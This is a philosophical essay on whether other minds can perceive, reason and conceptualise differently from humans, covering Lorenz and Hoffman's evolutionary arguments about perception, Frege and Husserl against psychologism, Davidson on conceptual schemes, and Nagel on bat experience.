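Hamilton's critics and defenders argued about a premise of this kind in the case of God. Mansel held that we have no direct awareness of what God is like, so we have to start from qualities we find in ourselves. On his view, we know what it is to be a person only from our own case, and we act in time and from earlier motives. Mansel believed that God is outside time, and he concluded that God's personality resembles ours only imperfectly and in a way we cannot understand. Whether or not we accept the theology, this is the right kind of argument, because Mansel identifies what is specifically human in our idea of a person and explains why God's mind lacks it.

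Mill objected that if God's goodness is of a different kind from ours, we have no right to call it goodness. Grote pointed out that Mill had a similar problem, because he had written that one of the strongest arguments for God's existence is that whoever made the eye must be able to see. When people see, Grote argued, they use nerves and muscles, have sensations, and draw on memories of past ones. God can do none of this in the way people do, so "see" must mean something different in God's case too.

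One way to meet Grote's point is to drop the human details from a concept such as "seeing" and ask what is left. A bee lacks our eye muscles and our kind of brain, but it uses light to find out where things are and to tell them apart. If that is all we mean by "seeing", we can say the bee sees and test this, for instance by blocking ultraviolet light and checking whether it still notices the pattern on a flower. In God's case we would also have to drop the eyes, the light and the time that seeing takes. Little would be left except that God knows what is there, and nobody could test that. The truth of the missing premise may therefore vary from one mind to another, and from one concept to another when applied to the same mind.

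The other mind might also have states for which we have no concept. Our knowledge of it would then be incomplete, but what we did know could still be correct, like the Greek traveller's knowledge of Troy. We can also form new concepts. In 1944 the American zoologist Donald Griffin introduced the word "echolocation" for how bats navigate by listening for the echoes of their own cries. To show that part of a mind must remain unknown to us, someone would have to argue that we could never form a concept that fits it. Hamilton's marble does not support that argument, because the Greek could have learned Hebrew.

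## Would evolution give us faculties that show the world as it is?

Evolution has in a sense tested our faculties, since animals that badly misjudged their surroundings tended to die before they had young. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz concluded that our faculties must fit the world fairly well. The American cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman started from the same theory of evolution and concluded that they almost certainly don't show us the world as it is.

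### Fins and hooves

In *Kant's Doctrine of the A Priori in the Light of Contemporary Biology* (1941), Lorenz agreed with Kant that people bring space, time and the idea of cause to their experience rather than learning them from it. But he thought these forms came from the workings of the brain, an organ that had evolved. A fish's fin suits water before the fish hatches, and a horse's hoof suits the steppe before the foal is born. Lorenz reasoned that the brain does not give the world its properties, just as the fin does not give water its properties.

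Lorenz therefore dropped Kant's claims that the forms reveal nothing about things in themselves and that they are absolutely valid. Kant had refused to treat our concepts as merely implanted in us, but Lorenz did treat them that way, and called the forms "inherited working hypotheses" that could be wrong in detail. He compared them to a newspaper photograph, which looks fine at a normal distance but breaks up into dots under a magnifying glass. Their limited accuracy would explain why Euclid's geometry works for throwing a stone but fails for light passing a galaxy.

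Lorenz also thought that the limits of knowledge differ between species. A water shrew learns its paths by rote, sniffing its way along, and then runs them at speed. If a path winds back close to where it started, the shrew still runs the whole loop, whereas a rat soon finds the short cut. Lorenz argued that when such different animals cope with the same layout in different ways, they are like independent witnesses whose stories broadly agree.

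A follower of Kant would reply that fish, water and shrews are all appearances in Kant's sense, so Lorenz has compared some appearances with others. That seems right, so Lorenz has offered an alternative to Kant's theory rather than a refutation of it. His theory is more attractive to anyone who finds Kant's arguments about space unconvincing.

A bigger problem for Lorenz is that something can fit the world without depicting it. A hoof suits firm ground, and someone who had seen only the hoof could guess that the ground was firm but could not draw a map of the steppe. Lorenz moves rather quickly from saying that our forms of thought fit the world to saying that they give us an image of it.

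### A frog that sees only good and bad

According to Hoffman's *interface theory of perception*, what we perceive is like the icons on a computer screen. Hoffman and Prakash (2014), in *Objects of consciousness*, point out that a blue rectangular icon does not mean that the file inside the computer is blue and rectangular. They say that a lion is likewise a symbol our species uses, and that whatever makes us see one almost surely does not resemble a lion.

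The case for this comes from evolutionary games, in which simulated animals with different ways of perceiving compete for resources. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. Suppose there are eleven grades of pool, from fresh to very salty. A *payoff function* gives the benefit of choosing each grade, and one example from the paper is 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2, 0.

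Suppose a frog can see a pool only as red or green. One frog's colours follow the quantity of salt, so grades 1 to 5 look red and grades 6 to 11 look green. Its red pools are worth 9.2 on average and its green pools 11, so it picks green. Another frog's colours follow the payoff, so grades 4 to 8 look green and the rest look red. Its green pools are worth 17.6 on average and its red pools only 4. Whenever both colours are on offer, the frog that sees payoff does much better, and its descendants take over. Even with its dividing line in the best position, the frog that sees quantity would average only 12.5 from the colour it picks.

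The winning frog cannot tell a nearly fresh pool from a very salty one. Both look red, because both are bad for eggs.

But the frog that sees quantity loses only because it has so few colours. If it saw grades 1 to 3 as red, 4 to 8 as green and 9 to 11 as blue, its colours would still follow the amount of salt, and it could choose green and do exactly as well as its rival did with two.

### The theorem

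Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, tried to prove a general result. They describe the world as a set of possible states, each with a payoff and a probability, and give the animal a set of signals that depend on the state. Two strategies then compete:

- The *Truth* strategy works out which state most probably produced each signal, looks up the payoff of that one state, and chooses the signal with the best result.
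- The *Fitness-only* strategy works out the average payoff of each signal over all the states that could have produced it, and chooses the highest.

Their example has three foods, worth 20, 4 and 3. I have turned their probabilities into numbers of items and their two signals into smells:

| Food | Worth | Items with a sweet smell | Items with a sharp smell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 20 | 1 | 3 |
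| Fair | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Poor | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Food that smells sweet is most likely fair and food that smells sharp is most likely poor, so an animal using Truth always chooses sweet. But sharp food is worth 6.6 on average, compared with 5 for sweet food, because more of it is rich. Animals using Fitness-only choose sharp and eventually drive those using Truth to extinction.

The theorem covers all possible payoff functions and probability distributions over the states. If there are *n* signals, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth, meaning that it would take over a very large population, is at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1). This minimum is 80% with eleven signals and 98% with 101. With three signals it is zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing in that case.

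In the proof, Fitness-only by definition chooses the signal with the highest average payoff, so Truth can never choose a better one. Truth avoids defeat only if both strategies rank the same signal highest. Prakash and colleagues put the probability of this at 2/(*n* − 1), dividing the *n* ways of agreeing by the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ways of pairing signals.

This calculation is doubtful. The figure *n*(*n* − 1)/2 counts only pairs of different signals, so it leaves out the cases where the two strategies agree. Correcting this alone would strengthen the argument, since two favourites picked independently and at random from eleven signals would differ ten times out of eleven. But the favourites are not independent, because both strategies use the same payoffs and probabilities. For example, if each state had its own signal, Truth would never misidentify a state, and the two strategies would always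 agree, however many signals there were.

The theorem also reveals less about perception than its name suggests, because both animals receive the same signals through the same senses and differ only in how they choose between them. Truth loses because it considers only the most likely possibility, like someone who never insures a house because it probably won't burn down. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) examines whether an animal in this model needs truth to be fit. In the food example, calculating the average payoffs requires knowing how often each food has each smell, which is knowledge about the world. Evolution could instead simply give the animal a liking for sharp smells, but that would help it only while its needs and surroundings stayed the same.

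### Animals with more than one thing to do

Berke and colleagues' frog also eats larvae, and the most nutritious ones live in fresh water. A frog that sees only how good a pool is for eggs cannot find them, because fresh and very salty pools look the same to it.

Berke and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 animals facing this kind of problem, again with eleven resources and two colours. Each animal made 100 rounds of choices, and those that did better left more offspring. Mutations occasionally changed which resources looked red and which looked green. The animals always knew which payoff function applied, but they could not change how the resources looked to them from one task to the next.

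With a single payoff function, colours that followed the order of the resources became the most common type in only 8% of simulations after 1,500 generations. This rose to 12% with five payoff functions, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. But an animal doesn't need thousands of tasks to evolve such colours if its tasks are different enough. With just two payoff functions that hardly overlapped, order-preserving colours became the most common type in every simulation.

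Martínez, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), reached a similar conclusion for an animal with one task and two sources of information. Some bark beetles choose a tree by its smell and bark colour. In his model, a weak smell is best when the bark is dark, and a strong smell when it is light. The beetle's smell system has no information about bark colour, so it cannot signal whether the tree is good. It does best to signal the strength of the smell, which the rest of the beetle can combine with the colour. This strategy scored 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best strategy that tracked payoff scored 0.44. The payoff strategy scored higher only when the best smell was nearly the same for both kinds of bark.

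These models are good evidence that evolution doesn't always favour perceiving payoff alone, but weaker evidence for Berke and colleagues' conclusion that people "perceive the world as it is". The winning animals in their simulations could mostly tell only whether a resource was in the upper or lower half of the scale. This gave them a little true information about the order of the resources, but the redness of a pool still doesn't resemble salt. Edelman (2014) defends this modest kind of truth in *Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots*, arguing that evolution should favour perceptions that are right about the relations between things.

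Berke and colleagues also assume that our goals do not change how things look. They cite the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Other psychologists dispute this assumption. If a pool looked different to a hungry frog than to one about to lay eggs, each appearance could track a single payoff. If a frog had a separate sense for each task, each sense could also track a single payoff. Berke and colleagues accept that the interface theory may be right about animals with few goals, such as dung beetles.

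### Hoffman's replies

Prakash and colleagues anticipated the objection that payoffs change. They said that both strategies face the same payoff function at any moment, so Fitness-only still has the advantage. This is a fair defence of the theorem, in which an animal can recalculate the value of each signal as its needs change. But it doesn't work for the frog that cannot tell fresh pools from salty ones, because its senses have already lost the information it would need to recalculate.

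Hoffman and Manish Singh considered multiple goals in 2012. According to Berke and colleagues, they saw "no principled reason why" more payoff functions would make perception truer, but left the question open until someone built detailed models. Berke and Martínez have now built such models, and their results give such a reason.

Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) address Edelman's kind of truth in a later reply, *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*. They ask whether structures we perceive, such as orders and symmetries, also exist in the world, and argue that hardly any possible payoff functions preserve such structures. For example, eleven different payoffs can be assigned to eleven grades of salt in 39,916,800 ways, but the payoffs steadily rise or steadily fall with the salt in only two of them.

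The calculation is correct, but it matters only if every assignment of payoffs is equally likely. In most assignments the payoffs vary erratically, so slightly more salt might turn the best pool into the worst. Berke and colleagues point out that perceiving saltiness would then be useless, and an animal would have no reason to evolve a sense of it. In the world we seem to live in, similar amounts of salt usually have similar effects. A payoff that peaks in the middle fits this pattern, and an animal with several such payoffs can benefit from perceiving the order of the amounts.

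*Between Interface and Truth* (2026) offers a mathematical theory between the two positions. When an animal uses the same perceptions for all its tasks, selection favours keeping exactly the distinctions those tasks require. If a frog only lays eggs, it can treat grades 2 and 10 as the same. Once it also has to find larvae, it needs to tell the two grades apart.

### Does the argument undermine itself?

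Hoffman goes much further than saying that we miss some distinctions. In Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), he writes that space, time, physical objects and causality are "a species-specific adaptation, not an insight". He adds that we should still avoid cliffs and snakes, because we should take our perceptions seriously, though not literally.

But biologists learned about evolution by looking at physical objects, such as fossils and living animals. If our perception of such objects gives us no insight into the world, it is hard to see why we should believe in evolution, which is the main premise of Hoffman's argument. A commentary published by the Psychonomic Society, *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, calls his thesis self-contradictory.

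One reply is that the theorem doesn't depend on fossils. *On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) reports that the theorem follows from the formal definition of "Universal Darwinism", which applies to anything that varies, copies itself and competes. This protects the mathematics, but we still have to observe the world to find out whether its payoffs are as jumbled as the theorem allows, and whether our ancestors had one task or thousands.

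Hoffman could also say that he is borrowing his opponents' premises. If trusting our senses leads us to accept evolution, and evolution shows that we should not trust them, then trusting them was a mistake. This argument is legitimate, like Russell's about physics, but it shows only that our senses mislead us somewhere. Russell could keep his physics, but if Hoffman gives up physical objects altogether, he also gives up the evidence that led him to distrust the senses.

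Lorenz's argument is circular too, because he relies on human faculties to learn about evolution and then uses evolution to support those faculties. The argument therefore proves little, though its conclusion could well be true. Hoffman has a different problem, because his conclusion, if true, would undermine his own evidence for it.

### Species with other needs

This dispute strengthens the selection claim, since both sides agree that an animal's needs influence which differences it can perceive. The contribution claim also still holds, because a frog's red and green need not resemble anything in the water. The ignorance claim would require Hoffman's stronger conclusion, which the models don't support. The games provide no support for the relative-truth claim, because in every one of them a pool contains a certain amount of salt, whatever any frog perceives.

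Hoffman and Singh (2012) note that payoffs depend on the world and on the kind of organism, its state and what it is doing. A species that used salty pools only for laying eggs might put fresh water and brine in one category, while a species that also fed in fresh water would separate them. Each species would be right about the differences it noticed. A biologist who knew what both species needed could predict which pools each would confuse, and test the prediction.

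We should expect human perception to be uneven in the same way. People use size, distance and shape for many purposes, so our sense of them is probably fairly accurate over the range that mattered to our ancestors. We have less reason to trust our unaided senses about very small or very fast things, or about anything that didn't affect our ancestors' survival.

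## Could another mind have a different logic, or concepts we cannot translate?

If evolution can give species different senses, it might also give them different ways of thinking. Silverweed looks different to a bee than it does to a person, but the two do not contradict each other. A species that rejected our logic would be harder to accommodate, since it would seem to contradict us about everything.

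Several German philosophers of the late nineteenth century took seriously the possibility that another mind could have a different logic. They did so because they thought that the laws of logic, such as the *law of contradiction* (a statement and its denial cannot both be true), describe how human minds work. Critics called this view *psychologism*, and Benno Erdmann defended a version of it in his *Logik* (1892).

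Erdmann reasoned that we know only our own kind of thinking and have to use it even when we try to picture another kind. So we cannot guarantee that every mind thinks as we do, or even that people always will. He concluded that the laws of logic are necessary only as long as our thinking keeps its present character. Nobody can imagine a different logic, but this did not trouble him, because we should expect it if logic comes from our make-up.

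But we should expect the same thing if the laws hold for everything. Dark windows don't prove that a shop is closed, because there may be a power cut. According to Kusch's history of the dispute, *Psychologism* (1995), the philosopher Edmund Husserl found this kind of mistake in Erdmann's argument.

### Frege and the unknown madness

In *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (1893), the German mathematician Gottlob Frege set out to derive arithmetic from logic, and he used the foreword to attack psychologism. His particular target was Erdmann's book, according to the translators' introduction to the English edition, *Basic Laws of Arithmetic*.

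Frege argued that "law of thought" is ambiguous. It can mean a law about what people *take to be true*, which psychologists might discover, or a law about what *is* true, which tells people how they ought to think if they want to be right. Suppose psychologists find that most people, when told that all roses are flowers and that some flowers fade quickly, conclude that some roses fade quickly. That would be a discovery about how people think, but the conclusion still wouldn't follow, since the flowers that fade quickly might all be poppies.

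Frege imagined beings who reject our logical laws. Erdmann could say only that one set of laws holds for them and another for us. Frege would say we had found "a hitherto unknown type of madness".

The beings could presumably say the same about us, so the remark proves nothing by itself. Frege's real objection was that Erdmann's view leaves no room to ask who is right. If the beings think a bridge both will and will not bear their weight, and we think it cannot do both, it seems sensible to ask who is right, because the safety of anyone crossing depends on the answer.

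Frege admitted that logic cannot justify its most basic laws, because logicians justify a law by deriving it from more basic ones and have to stop somewhere. He thought that even if human nature compels us to accept those laws, this is not a logical reason for them. Kant had similarly thought that an inborn belief in causes would not show that causes exist. So Erdmann may have been right about why people accept the law of contradiction, but it doesn't follow that the law is true only for people.

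### Truth relative to a species

Husserl (1900), in *Logical Investigations*, distinguished Protagoras' doctrine that truth is relative to individuals from the doctrine that it is relative to species. On the second, a judgement is true for a species if the species' constitution and laws of thought require its members to count it as true. Psychologism extends this claim to logic itself. Soffer (1991), in *The critique of relativism in the prolegomena to the logical investigations*, explains that Husserl was mainly concerned with logic but meant his criticism to apply to relativism more generally.

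Husserl begins with the meaning of "true" and "false". If truth depended on the species, the same proposition could be true for human beings and false for another species. But nothing can be both true and false, so this view conflicts with the meaning of the words used to state it.

A relativist will say that Husserl has left out the words "for human beings", much as Plato left out "for them" in his argument against Protagoras. Husserl replies that "true for human beings" is absurd unless it means the truths humans can discover. The relativist denies this, so the argument will persuade only people who already agree with Husserl. The philosopher Paul Natorp hinted at this problem in a 1901 review, and Husserl himself wrote that he could compel nobody to see what he saw.

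He has a better argument, which concerns what the other species means by "true" and "false". If its members mean what we do, the law of contradiction applies to what they say, because it is part of what we mean by those words. If they mean something else, they don't disagree with us. Similarly, someone who used the word "trees" for propositions could say that trees can be false without contradicting anything we say about trees.

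This argument leaves open whether every creature must have our concept of truth, but it shows that nothing would be true for us and false for a creature without that concept. Hermann Aschkenasy, one of the critics Kusch discusses, defended a relativism that accepts this. He thought we could form the idea of a consciousness that our logic does not govern, although we couldn't imagine it in any detail. But he granted that our notion of truth would not apply to such a consciousness, so he was not describing a second kind of truth.

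Husserl also distinguishes the act of judging from the content of the judgment. When a girl works out that two times two is four, her brain causes that thought at a particular moment. The fact that two times two is four has no cause and isn't tied to any moment. Husserl concludes that facts about how a species thinks cannot explain why what it thinks is true.

The Austrian philosopher Wilhelm Jerusalem objected that nobody can separate the two so cleanly. He argued that two species with completely different constitutions would share no contents of judgement, so Husserl could not speak of the *same* proposition as true for one and false for the other. Jerusalem meant this as a defence of relativism, but it undermines the relativist's best case. If the two species never judge the same thing, they never disagree, so we need not say that truth differs between them.

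Husserl also argued that if all truth came from the human constitution, there would be no truth without human beings. But then it would be true that there was no truth, which is a contradiction. Julius Schultz replied in 1903, "I smell scholasticism!" By the same reasoning, he said, if there were no speakers there would be no sentences, but there would still be the sentence "There are no sentences". We can use our own sentences to describe a world without speakers, and Schultz thought the same goes for truths.

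Schultz seems to be right that there is no contradiction, but his reply doesn't help the relativist much. A similar defence by Christoph Sigwart shows why. Sigwart held that only assertions can be true. On his view, the planets moved as the law of gravity requires before Newton, but nobody had yet said anything true about it. If he is right, there are no truths without thinkers. But the planets moved as they did regardless of what any species thought, and whether a description of their motion is true depends on how they move.

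The relativist's most serious difficulty concerns the make-up on which truth is supposed to depend. Suppose the make-up of some species forces its members to believe that no thinking beings exist. The relativist must then say that this belief is true for them. But it is true for them only because they exist, think, and have that make-up. We can therefore ask whether it is simply true that they do, or true only for somebody.

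If the claim that the creatures have a certain make-up is simply true, then some truths are not relative to a species, and the law of contradiction holds for them, since the creatures cannot both have that make-up and lack it. If the claim is true only for human beings, then the creatures' make-up depends on ours, and we have to ask the same question about ours. Erginel's dilemma for Protagoras has the same form. It works at least as well against a species relativist, who explains truth by pointing to biological facts. As Husserl noticed, those facts include the evolution of the species, so the relativist has to say that human beings came from a world that itself comes from human beings.

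Erdmann did not answer these arguments in detail. In the second edition of his book (1907), he wrote that he and Husserl were too far apart for a useful discussion, and left the verdict to neutral thinkers of a younger generation.

### Bad reasoning, other systems and true contradictions

Husserl insisted that many creatures may think illogically even if truth is not relative to a species. A law about which statements can be true together does not prevent anybody from believing statements that can't all be true. He quotes Friedrich Albert Lange, who observed that people can hold gross contradictions if they keep the conflicting beliefs in separate compartments of the mind. For example, a man may be sure that he never drinks on weekdays and also remember drinking wine on Tuesday, without noticing the contradiction until someone mentions both together.

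A species could be much worse than we are at checking its beliefs against each other. It might never compare what it believes about food with what it believes about predators. It would have a different psychology but not a different logic, and we could describe its mistakes using ours. We should also be slow to conclude that someone has made a mistake. Gerardus Heymans, a psychologist whom Husserl criticised, thought that people who seem to reason badly have usually misunderstood or misremembered the premises, and reason correctly from what they took them to be.

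Using another formal system is different from reasoning badly. In the early twentieth century the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer founded *intuitionism*, whose followers refuse to assume that every mathematical statement is either true or false. A well-known proof uses this assumption to show that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. An irrational number, such as √2, is one that no fraction of whole numbers equals exactly. If √2 to the power √2 is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives 2, so an example exists in either case.

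An intuitionist rejects this proof because it doesn't establish which of the two numbers is the example, but most mathematicians accept it. The two sides understand each other, and both accept the law of contradiction. In 1933 Kurt Gödel showed how to translate ordinary arithmetic into the intuitionist's system, roughly by replacing "there is a number" with "it is not the case that there is no such number". If visitors from another planet turned out to be intuitionists, we would have no reason to say that truth was different for them.

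Some philosophers go further and accept a few contradictions. Graham Priest argued in *In Contradiction* (1987) that the sentence "This sentence is false" is both true and false, because if it is true then it is false, and if it is false then it is true. But in standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose it is raining and not raining. Then it is raining, so either it is raining or the moon is made of cheese. But it is not raining, so the moon is made of cheese. Priest avoids this result by denying that the last step is always valid.

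A philosopher who disputes the law of contradiction may be wrong, but he has a human brain, and his colleagues can follow his arguments and publish replies. Disagreement about the law is therefore poor evidence that a mind is built differently from ours.

A mind that accepted *every* contradiction, by contrast, would believe that there is a bear in the cave and, just as firmly, that there isn't, so neither belief could give it a reason to stay out. Aristotle made this point about people who claim to reject the law of non-contradiction. He asked why such a person walks to Megara instead of staying at home and thinking about it, and why he doesn't walk into a well. A creature that avoids wells and bears must, at least in practice, distinguish between their being there and not being there.

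### Davidson on conceptual schemes

Husserl was much more willing to allow that other minds might have thoughts we could never have. He said that a normal adult needs about five years to learn the theory of Abelian functions, an advanced part of mathematics, and that a baby cannot understand it. Learning the mathematics of angels might take a human a thousand years, longer than anyone lives. Husserl distinguished the angels' theorems, which we would not understand but which might well be true, from contradictions, which we understand and can see are false. He added that even if the angels calculated by different methods, their theorems would not have to differ from ours.

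A *conceptual scheme* is the set of concepts by which a mind sorts what it meets. The American philosopher Donald Davidson, in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), argued that we cannot make sense of a scheme completely different from our own. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Having a conceptual scheme means having a language, and languages that we can translate into each other express the same scheme.
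2. So a completely different scheme would be a language that we could not translate at all.
3. To be a scheme for describing the world, and not just noise, its sentences would have to be largely true.
4. We cannot understand what it would be for the sentences of a language to be true without translating them.
5. So we cannot make sense of a completely different scheme.

The fourth step relies on work by the Polish logician Alfred Tarski. We can say what truth is for German sentences by listing facts such as that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half of that statement translates the German sentence. Davidson thought that this is our best account of truth, and that it gives the phrase "true but untranslatable" no meaning.

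He also considered partial failures of translation. Suppose that a ketch sails past and a friend admires the "handsome yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands. The friend may have misjudged the position of the smaller mast, or he may use "yawl" for what we call a ketch. We can sensibly choose between these explanations only because we agree with the friend about so much else, including that there is a boat and that it has two masts.

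Davidson concluded that an interpreter has to begin by assuming that most of what a speaker believes is true. Philosophers call this the *principle of charity*, though the reason for it is not generosity. If all the beliefs we took a stranger to have about rivers seemed false (that rivers are dry, have no banks and never contain fish), we would have no reason to think that the beliefs were about rivers.

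Husserl allowed that there could be a species whose judgements are always false. Kusch reports that Melchior Palágyi, another early critic, asked how we could know that we are not that species. If Davidson is right, no such species could exist, because creatures that were wrong about everything would not have beliefs about anything in particular.

Several steps of Davidson's main argument are open to doubt. The first step leaves out creatures without language. A bee sorts flowers differently from us, and we learn how by watching which ones it confuses, without translating anything. Davidson doubted that such animals have beliefs or concepts in the full sense, but they clearly divide up their surroundings in ways that might not match ours.

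The fourth step also needs more argument. If a reliable friend tells us that everything in a letter is true, we understand her even if we can't read the language the letter is written in. We seem to have a general idea of truth that does not depend on translating each sentence.

We can also sometimes recognise a language without translating it. Nobody has deciphered Linear A, a Cretan script more than three thousand years old, but scholars do not doubt that it records a language. Davidson could answer that they rely on the parts they understand, such as the numerals and some of the signs for goods, and that we could translate the rest if we had more tablets. This is a fair answer, but it shifts the question from what anyone has translated to what anyone *could* translate, and a creature's ability to translate depends on its faculties.

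### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel, another American philosopher, noted that people with a permanent mental age of nine cannot come to understand Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, or Gödel's theorem about the limits of proof. He imagined a species for which this mental age was normal. Its members could know a lot about the world and have a language that we could translate into part of ours, but they would never understand the equations.

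The equations would still hold in their world, even if nobody cleverer had ever existed. If a philosopher of that species argued that it makes no sense to speak of truths his kind could never understand, he would be wrong. Nagel saw no reason to think that we are in a better position, since there could be beings whose understanding exceeds ours as ours exceeds the philosopher's.

The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that reality must fit what human beings can conceive. It is less clearly a counterexample to Davidson, because his numbered argument concerned a total failure of translation and this failure is only partial. The nine-year-olds could translate what we said about dinner, the weather and each other. They would also have excellent evidence that the rest of our talk meant something, because people who talked that way could build radios.

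Someone might argue that partial failures of translation can add up to total failure. We understand most of what a slightly cleverer species says, that species understands most of what the next one says, and so on, until we reach a language we cannot translate at all. Davidson considered a similar chain, in which we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we cannot translate Plutonian. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were *translating* Plutonian, and not doing something else that we had mistranslated as "translating".

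We might not know whether the Plutonians have thoughts, but Nagel's point is that the answer does not depend on our evidence. The case of the nine-year-olds supports him, because they could be unable to tell that some very advanced visitors were speaking. So Davidson has shown something about when we are entitled to say that a creature has a language, but probably not that there could be no language we are unable to translate.

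### Thoughts closed to a kind of mind

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor gave a more general reason to expect limits. Any mind has some inborn structure that affects which concepts it can acquire. A mind with no such structure could learn nothing, because it would have no way to prefer one guess to another. But a structure that makes some concepts available probably makes others unavailable. Fodor thought nobody had described a way of learning concepts that avoids this.

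The British philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term *cognitive closure* in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* A type of mind is closed to a property or theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. Monkeys may be able to grasp things that rats cannot, and people things that monkeys cannot. This applies the selection claim to concepts instead of senses. In McGinn's view, a property closed to us might still be a real and ordinary part of nature, which another kind of mind would understand easily. He suspected that whatever links the brain to consciousness is such a property.

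In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with monkeys. He argued that a monkey cannot even understand questions about physics, whereas people can at least ask about the things supposedly beyond them. Human language also lets us form an unlimited number of new sentences, so he saw no reason to expect any particular problem to stay beyond our understanding.

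However, an unlimited number of thoughts need not include every thought, just as the infinitely many even numbers do not include three. We may also be able to ask only the questions whose answers we could in principle understand, and a few others, such as the question about consciousness. If there are questions we cannot ask, we will not have noticed any of them.

Language and instruments greatly extend what people can understand. Long division is easier on paper than in the head, and no single person understands every part of a modern aircraft, though the engineers together do. People have learned to work with ten-dimensional spaces that they cannot picture, and even to understand chess ideas that researchers first found inside a machine. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry argue that people may still be able to represent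 a theory they find impossible to picture. Quantum mechanics is baffling to imagine, but physicists can write it down, use it and test it.

These examples show that we can't discover our limits by looking at what an unaided person finds easy, but we may still have limits. An instrument can extend what people know further than it extends what they understand. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check more than a thousand cases in a proof that four colours are enough for any flat map. People know that the theorem is true, but many mathematicians complained that they did not understand why.

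Nobody has identified a truth that humans certainly cannot grasp, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since they would have to describe the truth well enough to show that it is beyond us. Fodor's general argument makes it likely that some such truths exist, but it gives us no reason to think that any particular difficulty is due to one.

### Wittgenstein's lion

The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." He did not explain the remark, and readers have interpreted it in several ways.

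On the most common reading, words have meaning because of what people do with them. We understand "promise" because we make arrangements with other people and rely on them. A lion lives so differently from us that, even if it spoke English sentences, we would not know what it was doing with them.

Dennett replied in *Kinds of Minds* (1996) that we would understand a talking lion perfectly well, but would learn little from him about ordinary lions, because language would have given him a very different mind. A lion who could tell us where he had hunted, and answer when we asked what he had caught, seems to share quite a lot of our life already. Lions also eat, sleep, fight and look after their young, as we do. Vicki Hearne, who trained animals and wrote about them, objected that lions and their trainers already make themselves understood to each other.

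The lines just before the remark suggest a less dramatic reading. Wittgenstein describes a traveller in a country with entirely strange traditions who has mastered the language but still cannot understand the people. He says this is not because they hide their thoughts. Such a traveller might translate every sentence spoken at a funeral and still not know why everyone is laughing. On this reading, we would not understand the lion because we would fail to see the point of his sentences, even if we could translate them, as we sometimes fail with other human beings.

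This reading fits the text best and makes the remark more plausible. It also makes the barrier less absolute, since a traveller can stay in the country and join in. How far anyone could join in a lion's life is a practical question, and the answer might differ for hunting and raising cubs.

### Interpreting an unfamiliar mind

Suppose that explorers meet creatures who seem to affirm and deny the same sentence about a river. The explorers should suspect their translation first. One word might mean both the river bed and the water in it, and in the dry season there may be a bed but no water. Similarly, English speakers sometimes say that it is and isn't raining when they mean that there is a light drizzle.

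The explorers can reasonably treat the law of contradiction as a constraint on translation, because a sentence that ruled nothing out would give its hearers no information. This does not justify assuming that the creatures reason well. If a translation works in hundreds of ordinary cases and the creatures still contradict themselves about their ancestors, the best explanation may be that they have never compared their beliefs on that subject.

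Davidson's principle of charity is useful in the same limited way. The explorers should expect the creatures to be mostly right about things the creatures deal with every day, such as where the water is and which plants are safe. The explorers have less reason to expect agreement about the stars or the gods, because people have disagreed about both even when they agreed about where the water was.

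If the creatures had no language, the explorers could not learn their concepts through translation. They would have to test what the creatures can tell apart, as researchers do with bees, and accept that several descriptions of those concepts may fit the results.

The explorers may never manage to translate some of the creatures' talk, but they can still look at what the creatures do with it. If the creatures use it to predict eclipses to the minute, it very probably describes something, even if no human can work out how. Failure to translate the talk does not show that it is noise, or that it expresses something profound.

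## Can we know what experience is like for a different kind of mind?

Explorers who had translated everything a creature said about a river might still wonder how the river looked to it. Thomas Nagel took up this kind of question twelve years before he wrote about the nine-year-olds. Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, argued that some facts about a bat's experience are beyond human concepts. His argument goes roughly like this:

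1. A creature has conscious experience if and only if there is something it is like to be that creature.
2. Bats have conscious experience.
3. We can fully understand what an experience is like only if we can take up the point of view of the creature that has it, and for that our own experience must be similar enough.
4. Most bats perceive mainly by echolocation, which does not work like any human sense, and we have no reason to think it feels like one.
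5. So we can form only a sketchy idea of what echolocation is like for a bat.
6. It is still like something definite for the bat, so there are facts that human concepts cannot capture.

"What it is like" here means how things are for the creature itself, not what they resemble in our experience. Nagel chose bats because they are mammals, and he thought people were less sure that animals more distantly related to us have experience.

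He supports the third step by describing what happens when we try to imagine being a bat. Someone can picture having webbed arms, catching insects in her mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day. But this tells her only what it would be like for *her* to behave as a bat does. She can also attribute general kinds of experience to bats, such as pain, hunger and some way of perceiving what is in front of them, but this gives her only a rough idea of what their experience is like.

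Nagel argues that the experience of a different kind of mind can have a definite character even if we can form only a sketch of it. Martians might likewise manage only a sketch of human experience. They would be wrong to conclude that our experience had no definite character, and we know this because we have that experience ourselves.

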